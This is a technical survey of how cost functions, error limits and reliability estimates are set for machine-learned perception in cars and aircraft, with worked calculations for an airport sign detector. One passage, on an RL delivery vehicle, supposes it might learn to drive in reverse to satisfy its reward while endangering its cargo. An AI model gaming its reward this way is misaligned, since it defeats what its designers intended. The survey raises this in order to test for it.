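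The costs of misses and false alarms determine when a detector should report a pedestrian. Suppose a miss has a cost of 100 and a false alarm has a cost of 1. If the probability of a pedestrian is p, not reporting has an expected cost of 100p and reporting has an expected cost of 1 − p. Reporting has the lower expected cost when 100p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/101, or just under 1 percent. In general, if correct decisions have zero cost, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs.

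Developers can apply the weights during training or afterwards. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs* (Scott, 2010) extended the calibration theorem to unequal costs. If a stand-in is calibrated for equal costs, multiplying its value on pedestrian images by 100/101 and on empty images by 1/101 makes it calibrated for the 100-to-1 case. Elkan (2001) found that rebalancing the training examples has little effect on Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, but did not study neural networks. For this reason, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* recommends training on the data as they are and moving the threshold afterwards.

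Moving the threshold works only if the model's small probabilities are accurate. A model that outputs 0.005 when the true probability is 0.02 will not report a pedestrian when it should. The threshold must also account for any change in how common pedestrians are. If half the training images contained pedestrians but only a tenth of those in service do, the model's probabilities will be too high, and the correct threshold on its output is about 0.083 instead of 0.0099. This correction follows from a theorem by Elkan, which assumes that pedestrians and empty scenes each look the same as they did in training.

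Cost matrices are easy to get wrong. Elkan found a mistake in one published with a well-known set of German loan applications. It gave a cost of 0 for refusing a bad customer, 1 for refusing a good one, 5 for lending to a bad one and 0 for lending to a good one. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the customer was, so both refusals must have the same cost. The missed profit was entered as a cost of refusing a good customer, while the profit from lending to one was left out. The mistake doesn't change any decision, because the bank should refuse when the probability of default is above 1/6 either way, but it does change the average cost, which is what a safety requirement limits. The equivalent mistake in a braking system would be to give every correct detection a cost of 0, even though hard braking for a real pedestrian can cause a rear-end collision.

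### Building system risk into the cost

A cost matrix assigns the same penalty to every miss. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) instead calculates how each error would affect the whole system. Its simplest example is a pendulum that a motor has to hold upright, using a camera to estimate the pendulum's angle. If the pendulum leans at 0.2 radians, estimates of 0.4 and 0.0 have the same squared error, but an estimate of 0.4 makes the motor push the pendulum back towards the vertical, while an estimate of 0.0 makes it do nothing, and the pendulum falls.

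The method begins with a controller that is already fixed and a rough model of how often the perception system errs in each state. Dynamic programming, which works out the cost of each state from the costs of the states that can follow it, then gives the distribution of future costs if the system makes a particular error now and typical errors later. From this distribution Corso and colleagues compute a risk ρ(s, ε) for error ε in state s. They can use the ordinary average or, to be cautious, the average over only the worst outcomes. The risk enters training in two ways. They add it to the usual cost, with a weight λ:

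training cost = usual cost + λ ρ(s, ε)

They also collect more training images from states where an error would raise the risk most compared with no error.

Their main test was a camera system that detects other aircraft so that a controller can climb or descend to avoid them. Detection mattered most when there was just enough time left to avoid a collision, and mattered little when a collision was seconds away, because by then it was too late to help. They trained standard object detectors on 10,000 simulated images each and tested them in 1,000 simulated encounters. Without avoiding action, every encounter would have ended in a near mid-air collision, which they define as passing within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally.

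Adding risk to the cost function alone made the system only slightly safer. Choosing the training images by risk cut near mid-air collisions by 33 percent, and doing both cut them by 37 percent. Standard measures barely changed, with precision going from 0.78 to 0.79 and recall from 0.38 to 0.39. The steady precision rules out the explanation that the new detectors simply reported aircraft more often.

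These results come from straight-line encounters in one simulator, with three training runs per method. Too much caution also caused problems in the pendulum experiments. If the calculation assumes the worst about every later error, it predicts that the pendulum will fall whatever the system does now, so accuracy brings no benefit. Corso and colleagues say that the method gives no safety guarantee. It also assumes that perception depends only on the current state, which excludes systems that combine several images over time. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) uses the same networks in the opposite direction, to search for levels of detection performance that keep the collision risk acceptable.

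### Scoring detections by danger

Work on cars has concentrated on the evaluation cost. The usual scores for detectors that place three-dimensional boxes around objects are mean average precision and the nuScenes detection score, named after a public collection of recorded drives. Both treat a box half a metre too near the same as one half a metre too far. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use a safety score that penalises a box if it fails to cover the object as seen from the car or puts it further away than it is. In closed-loop simulation, where the car reacts to what it detects, the collision rate had a correlation of 0.699 with mean average precision and 0.806 with the nuScenes score. Averaging the nuScenes score with the safety score raised the correlation to 0.925.

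Liao and colleagues also used the idea in training, weighting each part of an object by how close it is to the car. At their strongest setting, a point 8 metres away on a vehicle centred at 10 metres counts 2.4 times as much as the vehicle's centre. In a network that plans a path from camera images, the weighting cut the collision rate on nuScenes from 0.111 to 0.078 percent, averaged over ten training runs. The standard detection score fell from 52.43 to 51.46, so choosing a model by that score would have meant rejecting the one with fewer collisions.

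Researchers disagree on what makes a detection error dangerous. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) rejects a detection if it puts the object's nearest surface too far away. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats an object as critical if it is closer than a calculated safe distance, and *EPSM* (2025) also considers how severe a collision would be. A planner-based metric removes the need for a geometric rule by running the car's planning software on the detected objects and on the true ones, then measuring how far the planned paths diverge. But the score then depends on the planner and gives no physical measure of how bad a particular error was.

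Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, provide such a measure, with separate costs for misses and false alarms. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking the car would have needed to avoid it. If the object moves at constant speed, the formula is

a = v² / (2(d − v t))

where v is the closing speed, d the distance and t the reaction time. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, an object missed at 80 metres requires gentle braking of 0.65 m/s². At 12 metres it requires 5.6 m/s², which is well into the range they call critical. For a false alarm they add up the speed the car would lose by braking for something that isn't there. One phantom object lasted 19 seconds and never called for braking above 1.6 m/s², but would have cost the car 26 km/h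 in total.

Kaul and colleagues found that between 65 and 93 percent of the errors they examined fell below their thresholds for concern. Their scores also changed the ranking of detectors. On nuScenes, one system produced 40,172 phantom cars and another produced 36,239, but the second would have lost half again as much speed because its phantoms lasted longer. The order was reversed on a second collection of drives. The calculation does not account for lanes, and roughly 90 percent of the missed cars it marked as critical on nuScenes were not in the car's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find errors worth a closer look, but advise against using them for certification.

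### Rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by acting and receiving a reward, usually in a simulator. The reward function serves as the training cost with the sign reversed. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the AMLAS process to such models under the name AMLAS-RL. When engineers set the requirements, they also ask whether any would be hard to encode in the reward. They can subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, or count violations in a separate cost with its own limit and let training adjust the balance between reward and cost.

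The example is a simulated delivery vehicle with three requirements. It must reach its goal before its energy runs out on at least 60 percent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle on no more than 10 percent of missions. The vehicle is rewarded for getting closer to the goal and penalized 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. One collision is therefore as bad as 100 steps in unsafe zones, a ratio that appears in none of the requirements. The published formula also subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward collisions. This is probably a misprint, since the trained vehicle did learn to avoid collisions, but it is a reason for someone to check the reward against the requirements too.

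In 500 random trials, the vehicle reached its goal 60.8 percent of the time, collided in 5.4 percent of missions and spent an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues count all three requirements as met in these trials. But the limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, and the average would also be 15.5 if the vehicle spent 62 steps in unsafe zones in a quarter of the missions and none in the rest.

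### Is the cost function the requirement?

The cost function used for evaluation expresses part of a requirement in mathematical form. Burton's probabilistic contract, for example, amounts to a limit on an average zero-one cost. The requirement also needs the limit, the operating conditions and the confidence level, because the same cost can serve a requirement of one error in a hundred or one in a thousand. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Implementing requirements using ML*, come close to equating the cost function with the requirement when they describe training as optimising "error functions derived from requirements".

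The view is wrong for the training cost function. Ashmore and colleagues themselves encode the requirements as verification criteria in a separate step. In the aircraft experiment, most of the safety gain came from changing the training images while keeping the usual cost function. Two models trained with the same cost function differed by a third in how often they let aircraft come too close.

Even the evaluation cost can leave out much of the harm. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that it normally depends only on the prediction and the label, while human cost may also depend on the input. Engineers can include the input in the cost function, as the braking formula does with distance and speed, but each added variable requires more labelled data and another assumption about the rest of the system. For instance, the risk function for the aircraft detector holds for one controller, and engineers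 would have to recalculate it for an aircraft that climbs more slowly.

A cost function can also cover runs of consecutive misses if it scores whole journeys and assigns 1 to any journey with too long a run. In principle, almost any requirement can be written this way. But scoring journeys gives far fewer samples, because an hour of video at ten frames per second contains 36,000 images but only one hour-long journey. If the cost is 1 for a collision, it also measures the whole vehicle, so a supplier can't use it to verify a detector alone.

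Somebody also has to choose the weights. No data set contains the right ratio between the weight of a missed pedestrian and that of a needless stop, and the pedestrian, the passenger and the driver behind may each want a different ratio. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that society accepts hundreds of thousands of deaths a year on the roads but only tens in commercial aviation. Limiting misses and false alarms separately avoids an explicit ratio, but choosing the two limits involves the same judgement, and so does calculating the risk of each error. Corso and colleagues set the cost of an encounter at 150 minus the vertical separation in metres, so two aircraft passing 100 metres apart vertically incur a third of the cost of a collision, although the paper's definition of a near miss excludes such an encounter.

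A model can also score well by behaving in a way that nobody wanted. Imrie and colleagues suggest that their vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which would satisfy the reward but could endanger the goods on board. To catch such behaviour, they test with problem-specific measures in deliberately difficult situations. When they started the vehicle 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, it reached its goal on only 57.6 percent of missions and spent an average of 23.5 steps in unsafe zones. It failed two of the three requirements it had appeared to meet in the random trials.

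## Expected error and the probability of failure

Varshney and Alemzadeh write the expected error, the average evaluation cost in real use, as an integral:

R(f) = ∫∫ L(f(x), y) p(x, y) dy dx

Here f is the model and L is the evaluation cost. The operating distribution p(x, y) gives the probability density of input x occurring with correct answer y. It covers answers as well as inputs because the same blurred image may show a pedestrian on one occasion and a litter bin on another.

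Nobody can evaluate this integral for a realistic task, because that would require knowing p for every possible input, and even a 256 by 256 pixel colour image consists of 196,608 numbers. A complete record of a fleet's working life would still be only a large sample from p.

### Why expected error can be a probability

Under the zero-one cost, the expected error is exactly the probability of a wrong answer on a random input. Write X and Y for an input and its correct answer drawn from the operating distribution. Then

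R(f) = E[L(f(X), Y)]
= 1 · P(f(X) ≠ Y) + 0 · P(f(X) = Y)
= P(f(X) ≠ Y)

The second line holds because the cost is always 1 or 0. Pai proves the same result for models that give yes-or-no answers, but assumes that the input alone determines whether an answer is right. The three lines above also cover ambiguous images.

The result does not hold for other cost functions. If a miss costs 100 and a false alarm costs 1, an expected error of 0.19 is an average cost, not a probability.

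### Can a fixed model fail at random?

Engineers disagree about whether they may use this number as they would use the failure probability of a valve. They had the same disagreement earlier about conventional software. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) objects to the usual contrast between "random" hardware failures and "systematic" software failures. Software failures are systematic in the sense that a program that fails on an input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. But nobody knows when such an input will next arrive, so engineers need probabilities to describe when the failures will occur.

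On this view, engineers should describe how people will use the software in an operational profile, another name for the operating distribution, and test on inputs drawn from it. In work presented to a subcommittee of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, researchers set out to do this for a control system at a test reactor, using accident scenarios from a risk assessment as inputs.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) applies the argument to learned components. It accepts that they fail systematically, but systematic faults add to a system's failure rate whether or not anyone counts them. A learned component very probably still contains such faults when it enters service, and methods exist for estimating how often inputs will trigger them.

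Delseny and colleagues give a different reason: learned models have random errors as well as systematic ones because training is itself random. This is less convincing because the model installed in the aircraft is fixed and repeats its mistakes, even though chance affected which model training produced.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject the whole approach. The usual statistics assume that a program has the same probability of success each time it runs, and they give examples where it does not:

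- A program with a 16-bit counter might work 65,535 times and fail on the next run.
- A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and would have failed the next day.
- A million copies that each run for an hour give no assurance that any of them will run for two.

They also cite DO-178C, which expresses no confidence in the methods then available for predicting software reliability. But the passage concerns predictions from development data, such as the rate at which developers find defects, so it does not rule out testing on random inputs.

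Khlaaf (2023) makes a related objection in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Fault trees and similar techniques came from hardware, where engineers have measured how often parts break. AI systems fail because of how people designed them, and knowing the failure rate does not help find the design flaw.

The counter example applies only to programs that retain memory of earlier runs, and many neural networks do not. Pai notes that the output of a feedforward network, in which signals pass from input to output without loops, depends only on the current input. The software around the network may still have a memory, for instance if it combines detections from several images.

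The leap-day example is harder to answer. Littlewood would say that the test did not represent operation, since a reliability figure applies only to a program in a particular environment. Daniels and Tudor reply that it is very difficult to identify everything in the environment that the software depends on. That seems right for a camera, because there is no obvious limit to the things that can change an image. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) suggests treating learned components like hardware, whose failure probability varies with temperature. But engineers already know that temperature matters to hardware, and they may not discover that a certain kind of shadow matters to a model until the model has failed in it.

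Successive inputs also resemble each other. Pai concedes this for the airport sign detector, but still treats its misses as independent when setting the requirement. Pai argues that random behaviour lies between a model that is always right and one that is always wrong. This does not make the requirement safe, because combining several images does not help if the detector always misses a sign, as with the pedestrians missed in every image. Pai does require verification on realistic, correlated data, which should expose such misses if the tests cover the whole component.

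Despite Khlaaf's objection, engineers can estimate how often a model fails and also investigate why. Khlaaf objects to deriving probabilities from the failure rates of components. Pai does this by entering the network's misses in a fault tree, although under recommended aviation practice a fault tree contains only hardware failures. Khlaaf still accepts some probabilities, and an example in the same paper gives biased output from a language model a likelihood of between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹.

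The equality proof requires only that inputs come from some distribution, so it holds for a model whose errors are entirely systematic. The two sides still dispute whether anyone can know that distribution well enough to use the result. They disagree less about very small probabilities. Littlewood finds that testing can justify only fairly modest claims, and Daniels and Tudor agree that significant results take a very large number of operating hours.

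### What the average hides

Suppose two models each have an expected error of 0.001 and process ten images per second. The first is wrong on one image in a thousand, whatever the conditions. The second is wrong on every image taken in low sun, which occurs during 0.1 percent of driving, and right on all others.

In 1,000 hours of driving, the even model makes about 36 errors every hour, and the next image nearly always corrects them. The low-sun model makes no errors for 999 hours and 36,000 in the remaining one. If a collision requires several consecutive errors, the even model is nearly harmless and the low-sun model is dangerous. If one error were enough, the low-sun model would be safer, because it would put people at risk in only one hour out of a thousand instead of every hour. The low-sun model may also be easier to fix. If the car can recognise low sun, developers can exclude that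 condition from the operating domain and have the car hand control to the driver, which leaves zero error in the remaining domain.

Engineers can reveal the difference by dividing the inputs into groups. If group g makes up a share w_g of operation and has an error of R_g, then

R = Σ w_g R_g, and therefore R_g ≤ R / w_g

If the average error is 0.001, the error is at most 0.002 in a group that makes up half of all driving and at most 0.1 in a group that makes up 1 percent. In a group as rare as low sun, the error can still be as high as 1. Keeping the error in low sun below 0.01 through the average alone would require an average below 0.00001, which is a hundred times stricter. A separate limit for low sun is more practical, as is a limit on the worst-group error, which is the largest R_g. The worst-group error is 0.001 for the even model and 1 for the low-sun model.

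The worst-group error depends on the choice of groups. With driving split equally between day and night, the low-sun model has an error of 0.002 by day and zero by night, which looks harmless. Making the groups smaller and smaller does not solve the problem either. With one input per group, any model that ever makes a mistake has a worst-group error of 1, provided each input has a single correct answer.

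Varshney and Alemzadeh object more generally to expected error as a measure of safety. They define safety as reducing both risk (the expected cost of harm) and epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty that more knowledge could in principle remove). Expected error leaves out epistemic uncertainty. The training data may come from a different distribution than the data in operation, and developers may have no way of finding out what the operational distribution is. Some kinds of input may be so rare that the training data contain none, and the model's outputs for them depend entirely on assumptions built into that type of model.

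They also point out that a real system makes a finite number of predictions, so its observed error rate can be much higher than its expected error. For example, a system with an expected error of 0.001 that makes 100 independent predictions has a 9.5 percent chance of at least one error, and a single error would make its observed rate 1 percent. This is more a warning about how to read the expected error than a reason to abandon it, since the calculation uses the expected error. The point about rare inputs is more serious, because even an accurate estimate of the average hardly reflects them.

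One alternative they describe is to consider a range of possible distributions, labelled θ, and choose the model h that makes

max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

as small as possible, where R*(θ) is the lowest error that a model could achieve if θ were known. Developers then do not need to know the exact distribution. They do have to choose the range, and a range in which low sun is always rare would not protect anyone from the low-sun model. Another option is to limit the ratio between groups. Borrowing a rule from discrimination law, Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest that the risk to a protected group should be at most 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. A ratio needs an absolute limit beside it, since a model that is wrong 20 percent of the time for both groups would comply.

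### Errors per demand and per hour

Expected error is a probability per input, whereas engineers usually set safety objectives per demand, as for reactor protection, or per hour, as for aircraft. The general standard for safety-related electronics, IEC 61508, uses both units. Daniels and Tudor explain that its highest level corresponds to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ failures per demand for systems that rarely have to act, and between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for those in frequent or continuous use. The ranges differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the number of hours in a year, so they roughly agree for a system that has to act once a year.

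*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) derives the acceptable error probability of a learned component from the hourly failure limit L and the number of demands per hour D. When failures are rare, the error probability per demand can be at most L/D. If the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour and a pedestrian steps in front of the car twice an hour, the system may fail in at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ of these encounters.

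The limit on the probability of failure per demand depends on what counts as a demand. If engineers counted each of the 36,000 images per hour, the limit would be about 3 × 10⁻¹² per image, which no test could confirm. They should count encounters instead, because that is when the car has to act. But they then need to know how errors on single images combine into a failed encounter, which they cannot work out from the expected error per image.

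### The lowest error any model could reach

Some errors remain however good the model is. Delseny and colleagues call R*, the lowest expected error of any possible function, the Bayes risk. For a yes-or-no question under the zero-one cost, it is

R* = E[min(η(X), 1 − η(X))]

where η(x) is the probability that the true answer is yes, given input x. The best possible model picks the more likely answer for each input and is wrong whenever the less likely one is true.

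Suppose 1 percent of images are so foggy that anyone can infer only a 30 percent chance of a pedestrian, and the rest are clear. The best answer for a foggy image is "no pedestrian", which is wrong 30 percent of the time, so R* is 0.003. No model can then meet a requirement of 0.001 using those images. Adding radar might make the requirement achievable, because it changes the input.

The rest of the error, R(f) − R*, is the excess risk, which developers may be able to reduce with a larger network, more data or a better training algorithm. Developers usually cannot calculate either R* or R(f), so when a model misses its target they may not know whether to collect more data or buy a better sensor.

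### Estimating reliability cell by cell

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate the expected error of classifiers under the zero-one cost, which they call the probability of misclassification per random input. They divide the input space into small cells and calculate

λ = Σ Op_i λ_i

where Op_i is the probability that an input in service falls in cell i, and λ_i is the model's error rate within that cell.

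Their simplest example is a set of points on a square, each belonging to one of two classes. The method has four steps:

1. Find the smallest distance between two points of different classes, here 0.004013, and make the cells slightly smaller, so that each should contain only one class. This gives 250 × 250 cells.
2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by spreading every data point into a small hump of probability and adding up the humps.
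3. Take the correct label of each cell from the data points in it, then run the model on random points in the cell and count the errors. If data points of different classes do turn up in one cell, set its error rate to 1.
4. Add up the weighted error rates and calculate an upper confidence bound from the uncertainty of the estimates.

In this example, the average error over all cells was 0.0030 when each counted equally. Weighting them by use raised the figure to 0.0049, because the model made most of its errors near the boundary between the classes, where the points were also densest. Dong and colleagues repeated the calculation on two other artificial data sets, one sparse and one dense:

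| Data set | Error on test set | Estimated expected error | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.0180 | 0.004891 | 0.004899 |
| Sparse | 0.0800 | 0.008290 | 0.008319 |
| Dense | 0.0079 | 0.005249 | 0.005252 |

The upper bounds are all below the test error, by a factor of nearly ten for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the robustness of the models, whose output seldom changes within a cell. But if the test points follow the operating distribution, the test error estimates the same quantity as λ, so such large gaps suggest that the method underestimates that quantity.

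The likely cause is the treatment of cells with no data points. These cells have no correct label available, so the method uses whichever answer the model gives most often. If the model is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method treats its mistake as the correct label and estimates its error rate there as zero. The low-sun model would get a perfect score in low sun if nobody had collected labelled images in those conditions. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes a strong assumption about regions where the model performs very badly, and suggest that people could label some of those cells. The confidence bound does not account for the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

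Photographs have far too many possible cells to examine one by one, so Dong and colleagues use a second neural network to compress each image to a handful of numbers, estimate the operating distribution from the compressed data, and test the model on slightly altered versions of randomly selected images. They tried this on two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand deliberately misleading changes to its inputs, reduced the estimated expected error on both but raised the ordinary test error on CIFAR-10 from 8.5 to 16.3 percent. Which of the two CIFAR-10 models is more reliable depends on whether such small alterations occur in service, and the method assumes that every alteration within a cell is equally likely.

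Dong and colleagues also tested object detectors for two robots. Adversarial training improved the estimate for a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and an oil barrel. For a real wheeled robot that read five kinds of traffic sign, adversarial training cut the detector's mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that a loss of this size can make a model less reliable overall.

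The version for photographs has a further problem with its weights. It selects images at random from the data set and weights each by how common that kind of image is. If the data already reflect operation, as Dong and colleagues assume, it both selects common images more often and gives them more weight. Suppose two equally varied kinds of image make up 90 and 10 percent of operation. The rare kind then gets only about 1.2 percent of the total weight, so a model that is always wrong on the rare kind and always right on the common kind would appear to have an expected error of about 0.012 when the true figure is 0.1.

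## Deriving an error limit from a system safety objective

Developers can measure how often a network misses a sign in single images, but a safety objective limits failures per hour or per flight. For the airport sign detector, Pai calculates a per-image limit from a per-flight one. The example and most of its numbers come from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), which derives a looser limit.

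### Dividing the objective

The fault tree starts from a malfunctioning alert, meaning one that appears when it should not or fails to appear when it should. This happens if the cockpit warning system malfunctions or if the braking controller sends it the wrong signal. The controller may do so because of its own faults or because the learned component gave it a wrong output about a sign. The system has no backup channel, so any one of these faults can cause a malfunctioning alert, and engineers add their probabilities. The tree omits errors in conventional software, so engineers divide the whole failure allowance between hardware failures and sign-detection errors.

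Dmitriev and colleagues treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. Pai reclassifies it as a malfunction, because an alert can be missing while all the equipment is working. This doesn't change the numbers, since both hazards have an objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

Sign detection may fail with a probability of up to 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. This is about a tenth of the safety objective, which is 4 × 10⁻³ over the assumed four-hour flight. An aircraft passes two No Entry signs per flight on average, so the limit for each sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai also labels this halved figure "per flight", but it makes sense only per sign, because two encounters at 2 × 10⁻⁴ each add up to the 4 × 10⁻⁴ allowed per flight.

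### Twelve images and a threshold

If the component judged each sign from one image, the network could miss no more than one sign image in 5,000. But the component has time to use several images. An aircraft taxiing at the assumed maximum of 30 knots covers 15.4 metres per second, and the component has to work from 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 while braking at 6 m/s². That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for detecting the sign. The design allows 12 images in this window, which implies a rate of about ten per second.

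The component confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. Let p be the probability of a miss in one image, and assume that p is the same for every image and that the images are independent. Any particular pattern of k misses and 12 − k detections then has probability pᵏ(1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ. The number of such patterns is C(12, k) = 12! / (k! (12 − k)!), which is 792 for seven misses. Adding up all the cases in which the component fails gives the binomial formula

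P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

For p = 0.1, the terms are:

- seven misses: 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ = 4.68 × 10⁻⁵
- eight misses: 495 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁴ = 0.32 × 10⁻⁵
- nine or more misses: about 0.02 × 10⁻⁵

On these assumptions, a network that misses one image in ten gives a total of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, or one missed sign in 20,000. This is a quarter of what the objective allows. The highest acceptable value of p is about 0.124, where the total reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai specifies 0.1 to leave a margin.

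The limit depends heavily on the confirmation threshold:

| Detections needed out of 12 | Misses that cause a failure | Highest p that meets 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.172 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.230 |

With a lower threshold, a worse network can meet the requirement, but false alerts become more likely. Suppose the network reports a sign in 5 percent of images that contain none, independently each time. The chance of at least six false detections in 12 images is about 1 in 90,000, and the chance of at least five is about 1 in 5,400. Lowering the threshold from six to five therefore makes a false confirmation about 17 times as likely. False confirmations also have many opportunities to occur, because an aircraft spends far more time away from No Entry signs than near them. Pai's derivation covers only encounters with a sign present, and the paper acknowledges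 that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic. Both kinds of error count toward the same limit in the fault tree, so a full derivation would have to divide the 2 × 10⁻⁴ between them.

The written requirements limit the network's expected error to 0.124 and the share of signs it misses in testing to 0.1. The gap between the two limits allows for chance variation in a finite test. Pai uses half of this gap to calculate that the test needs 26,393 independent images. The formula does not hold for images used in training. The limit on expected error has to apply only to images of signs. If 1 percent of all images contain a sign, a network that never reports one has an expected error of 0.01 over all images, well below the limit of 0.124.

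A further requirement caps the "tolerable miss ratio", the share of misses among the 12 images, at 0.187. This is the average plus one standard deviation for a network with p = 0.1. If the cap applies to each group of 12, it permits at most two misses and conflicts with the other requirements. A network that exactly meets the limit of 0.1 will have three or more misses in about 11 percent of encounters, and up to six misses are harmless because the component still confirms the sign.

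### The earlier limit of 0.19

Dmitriev and colleagues set the threshold at five detections and allowed a miss probability of up to 0.19. They used the Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial when events are rare, and acknowledged that the binomial would be more precise.

With a threshold of five, the component fails when the network misses eight or more images. For p = 0.19 the binomial formula gives

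495 × 0.19⁸ × 0.81⁴ + 220 × 0.19⁹ × 0.81³ + … ≈ 4.0 × 10⁻⁴

This is twice the allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. Over a flight with two signs, the failure probability is 8 × 10⁻⁴, against the paper's target of 4 × 10⁻⁴. The limit would be almost exactly right if aircraft passed one sign per flight instead of two. To meet the target with two signs, p has to stay below about 0.17. The small difference from 0.19 matters because the main term contains p⁸, so raising p by a tenth roughly doubles the failure probability.

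The choice of distribution does not explain the discrepancy. With the same average of 2.28 misses per encounter, the Poisson distribution gives a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻³ for eight or more misses, six times the binomial figure. Using it this way would have led to a stricter limit of about 0.13. Pai calls the justification for 0.19 weak and does not show where the figure comes from.

### When the images resemble each other

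The binomial formula assumes that the images are independent, but these are far from it. In 1.2 seconds the sign grows by less than a third in the camera's view, and the light, the weather and the condition of the paint hardly change. If the network misses a faded sign in the first image, it will probably miss it in the next one too.

Pai's defence is that random errors lie between the best case and the worst. The limits follow mathematically from the safety objective, so Pai argues that any network developers verify against them, using correlated images, will also meet the objective. Pai adds that a single channel is the weakest architecture, which makes the starting allowance conservative.

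A small calculation shows the trouble with this. Suppose that in a fraction r of encounters all 12 images have the same outcome, which is a miss with probability 0.1, and that in all other encounters the images are independent. The miss probability per image is still exactly 0.1, but the component now fails with probability

0.1 r + 0.00005 (1 − r)

| Share of encounters with one common outcome, r | Probability of not confirming a sign | Compared with the objective |
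|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 | a quarter |
| 0.15% | 0.0002 | equal |
| 1% | 0.00105 | 5 times |
| 10% | 0.010 | 50 times |
| 100% | 0.1 | 500 times |

So if more than about one encounter in 670 is of this kind, the component fails to meet the safety objective even though the network meets its error limit. Weaker dependence can have the same effect. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network has an independent 50 percent chance of missing it in each image. The component will fail to confirm 39 percent of these signs. Even if the average error over all images stays at 0.1, the failure probability rises to about 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, more than twice the objective.

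Engineers could choose a limit that holds however the errors cluster. A network with a miss probability of p misses 12p images per encounter on average, and every failed encounter includes at least seven misses, so the share of failed encounters cannot exceed 12p/7. For p = 0.1, this guarantees only a failure rate of at most about 17 percent. Guaranteeing a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would take a miss probability below about 0.00012, roughly a thousand times lower than 0.124.

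The limit can also reject a safe network. Suppose a network always misses the sign in the first four images, when the sign is furthest away, and always detects it in the other eight. Its miss probability is one in three, but the component confirms every sign. Pai describes the derived limits as the minimum requirements, which is true only for networks with independent errors. Random behaviour may well lie between the best case and the worst, but a real network could fall on either side of it.

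Even with correlated test data, developers have to count encounters rather than images, because the average miss rate is the same whatever the value of r. The first requirement on Pai's list applies to encounters and states that the probability of the component failing to confirm a sign must be below 2 × 10⁻⁴. Developers should test this requirement directly by running complete image sequences from many separate encounters through the whole component and counting the signs it does not confirm. Pai asks developers to verify all ten requirements on correlated data, which would include this test, but a team that adopted only the image-level limit of 0.1, which is much easier to check, would miss it. The image-level limit is still useful as a target during training.

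Engineers can also make the errors less correlated by adding a different kind of sensor. The National Academies suggest radar or lidar, which can work well where camera-based recognition fails. Either should help more than a thirteenth image from the same camera. Applying the 0.124 limit separately to night, rain and low sun would address causes that engineers anticipated, but it would miss the faded sign unless someone had listed faded signs as a condition.

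### Following errors round the loop

The sign detector makes one decision within one short window. But when a network steers an aircraft continuously, each error changes the aircraft's position and therefore what the camera sees next, so there is no fixed group of images to count. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) therefore models the whole loop of camera, network, controller and aircraft. It studies TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway and its angle to that line. The system fails if the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

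The study replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. It divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, ran the network on 11,108 labelled images, and counted the network's answers for each true state. For the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network's estimate was "straight" in 67.5 percent, "left" in 30.4 percent and "right" in 2.1 percent. The study then combined the table with the controller's rules and a simple model of how the aircraft moves to form a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. A program called a probabilistic model checker uses this chain to calculate the chance of reaching a failure within a given number of steps.

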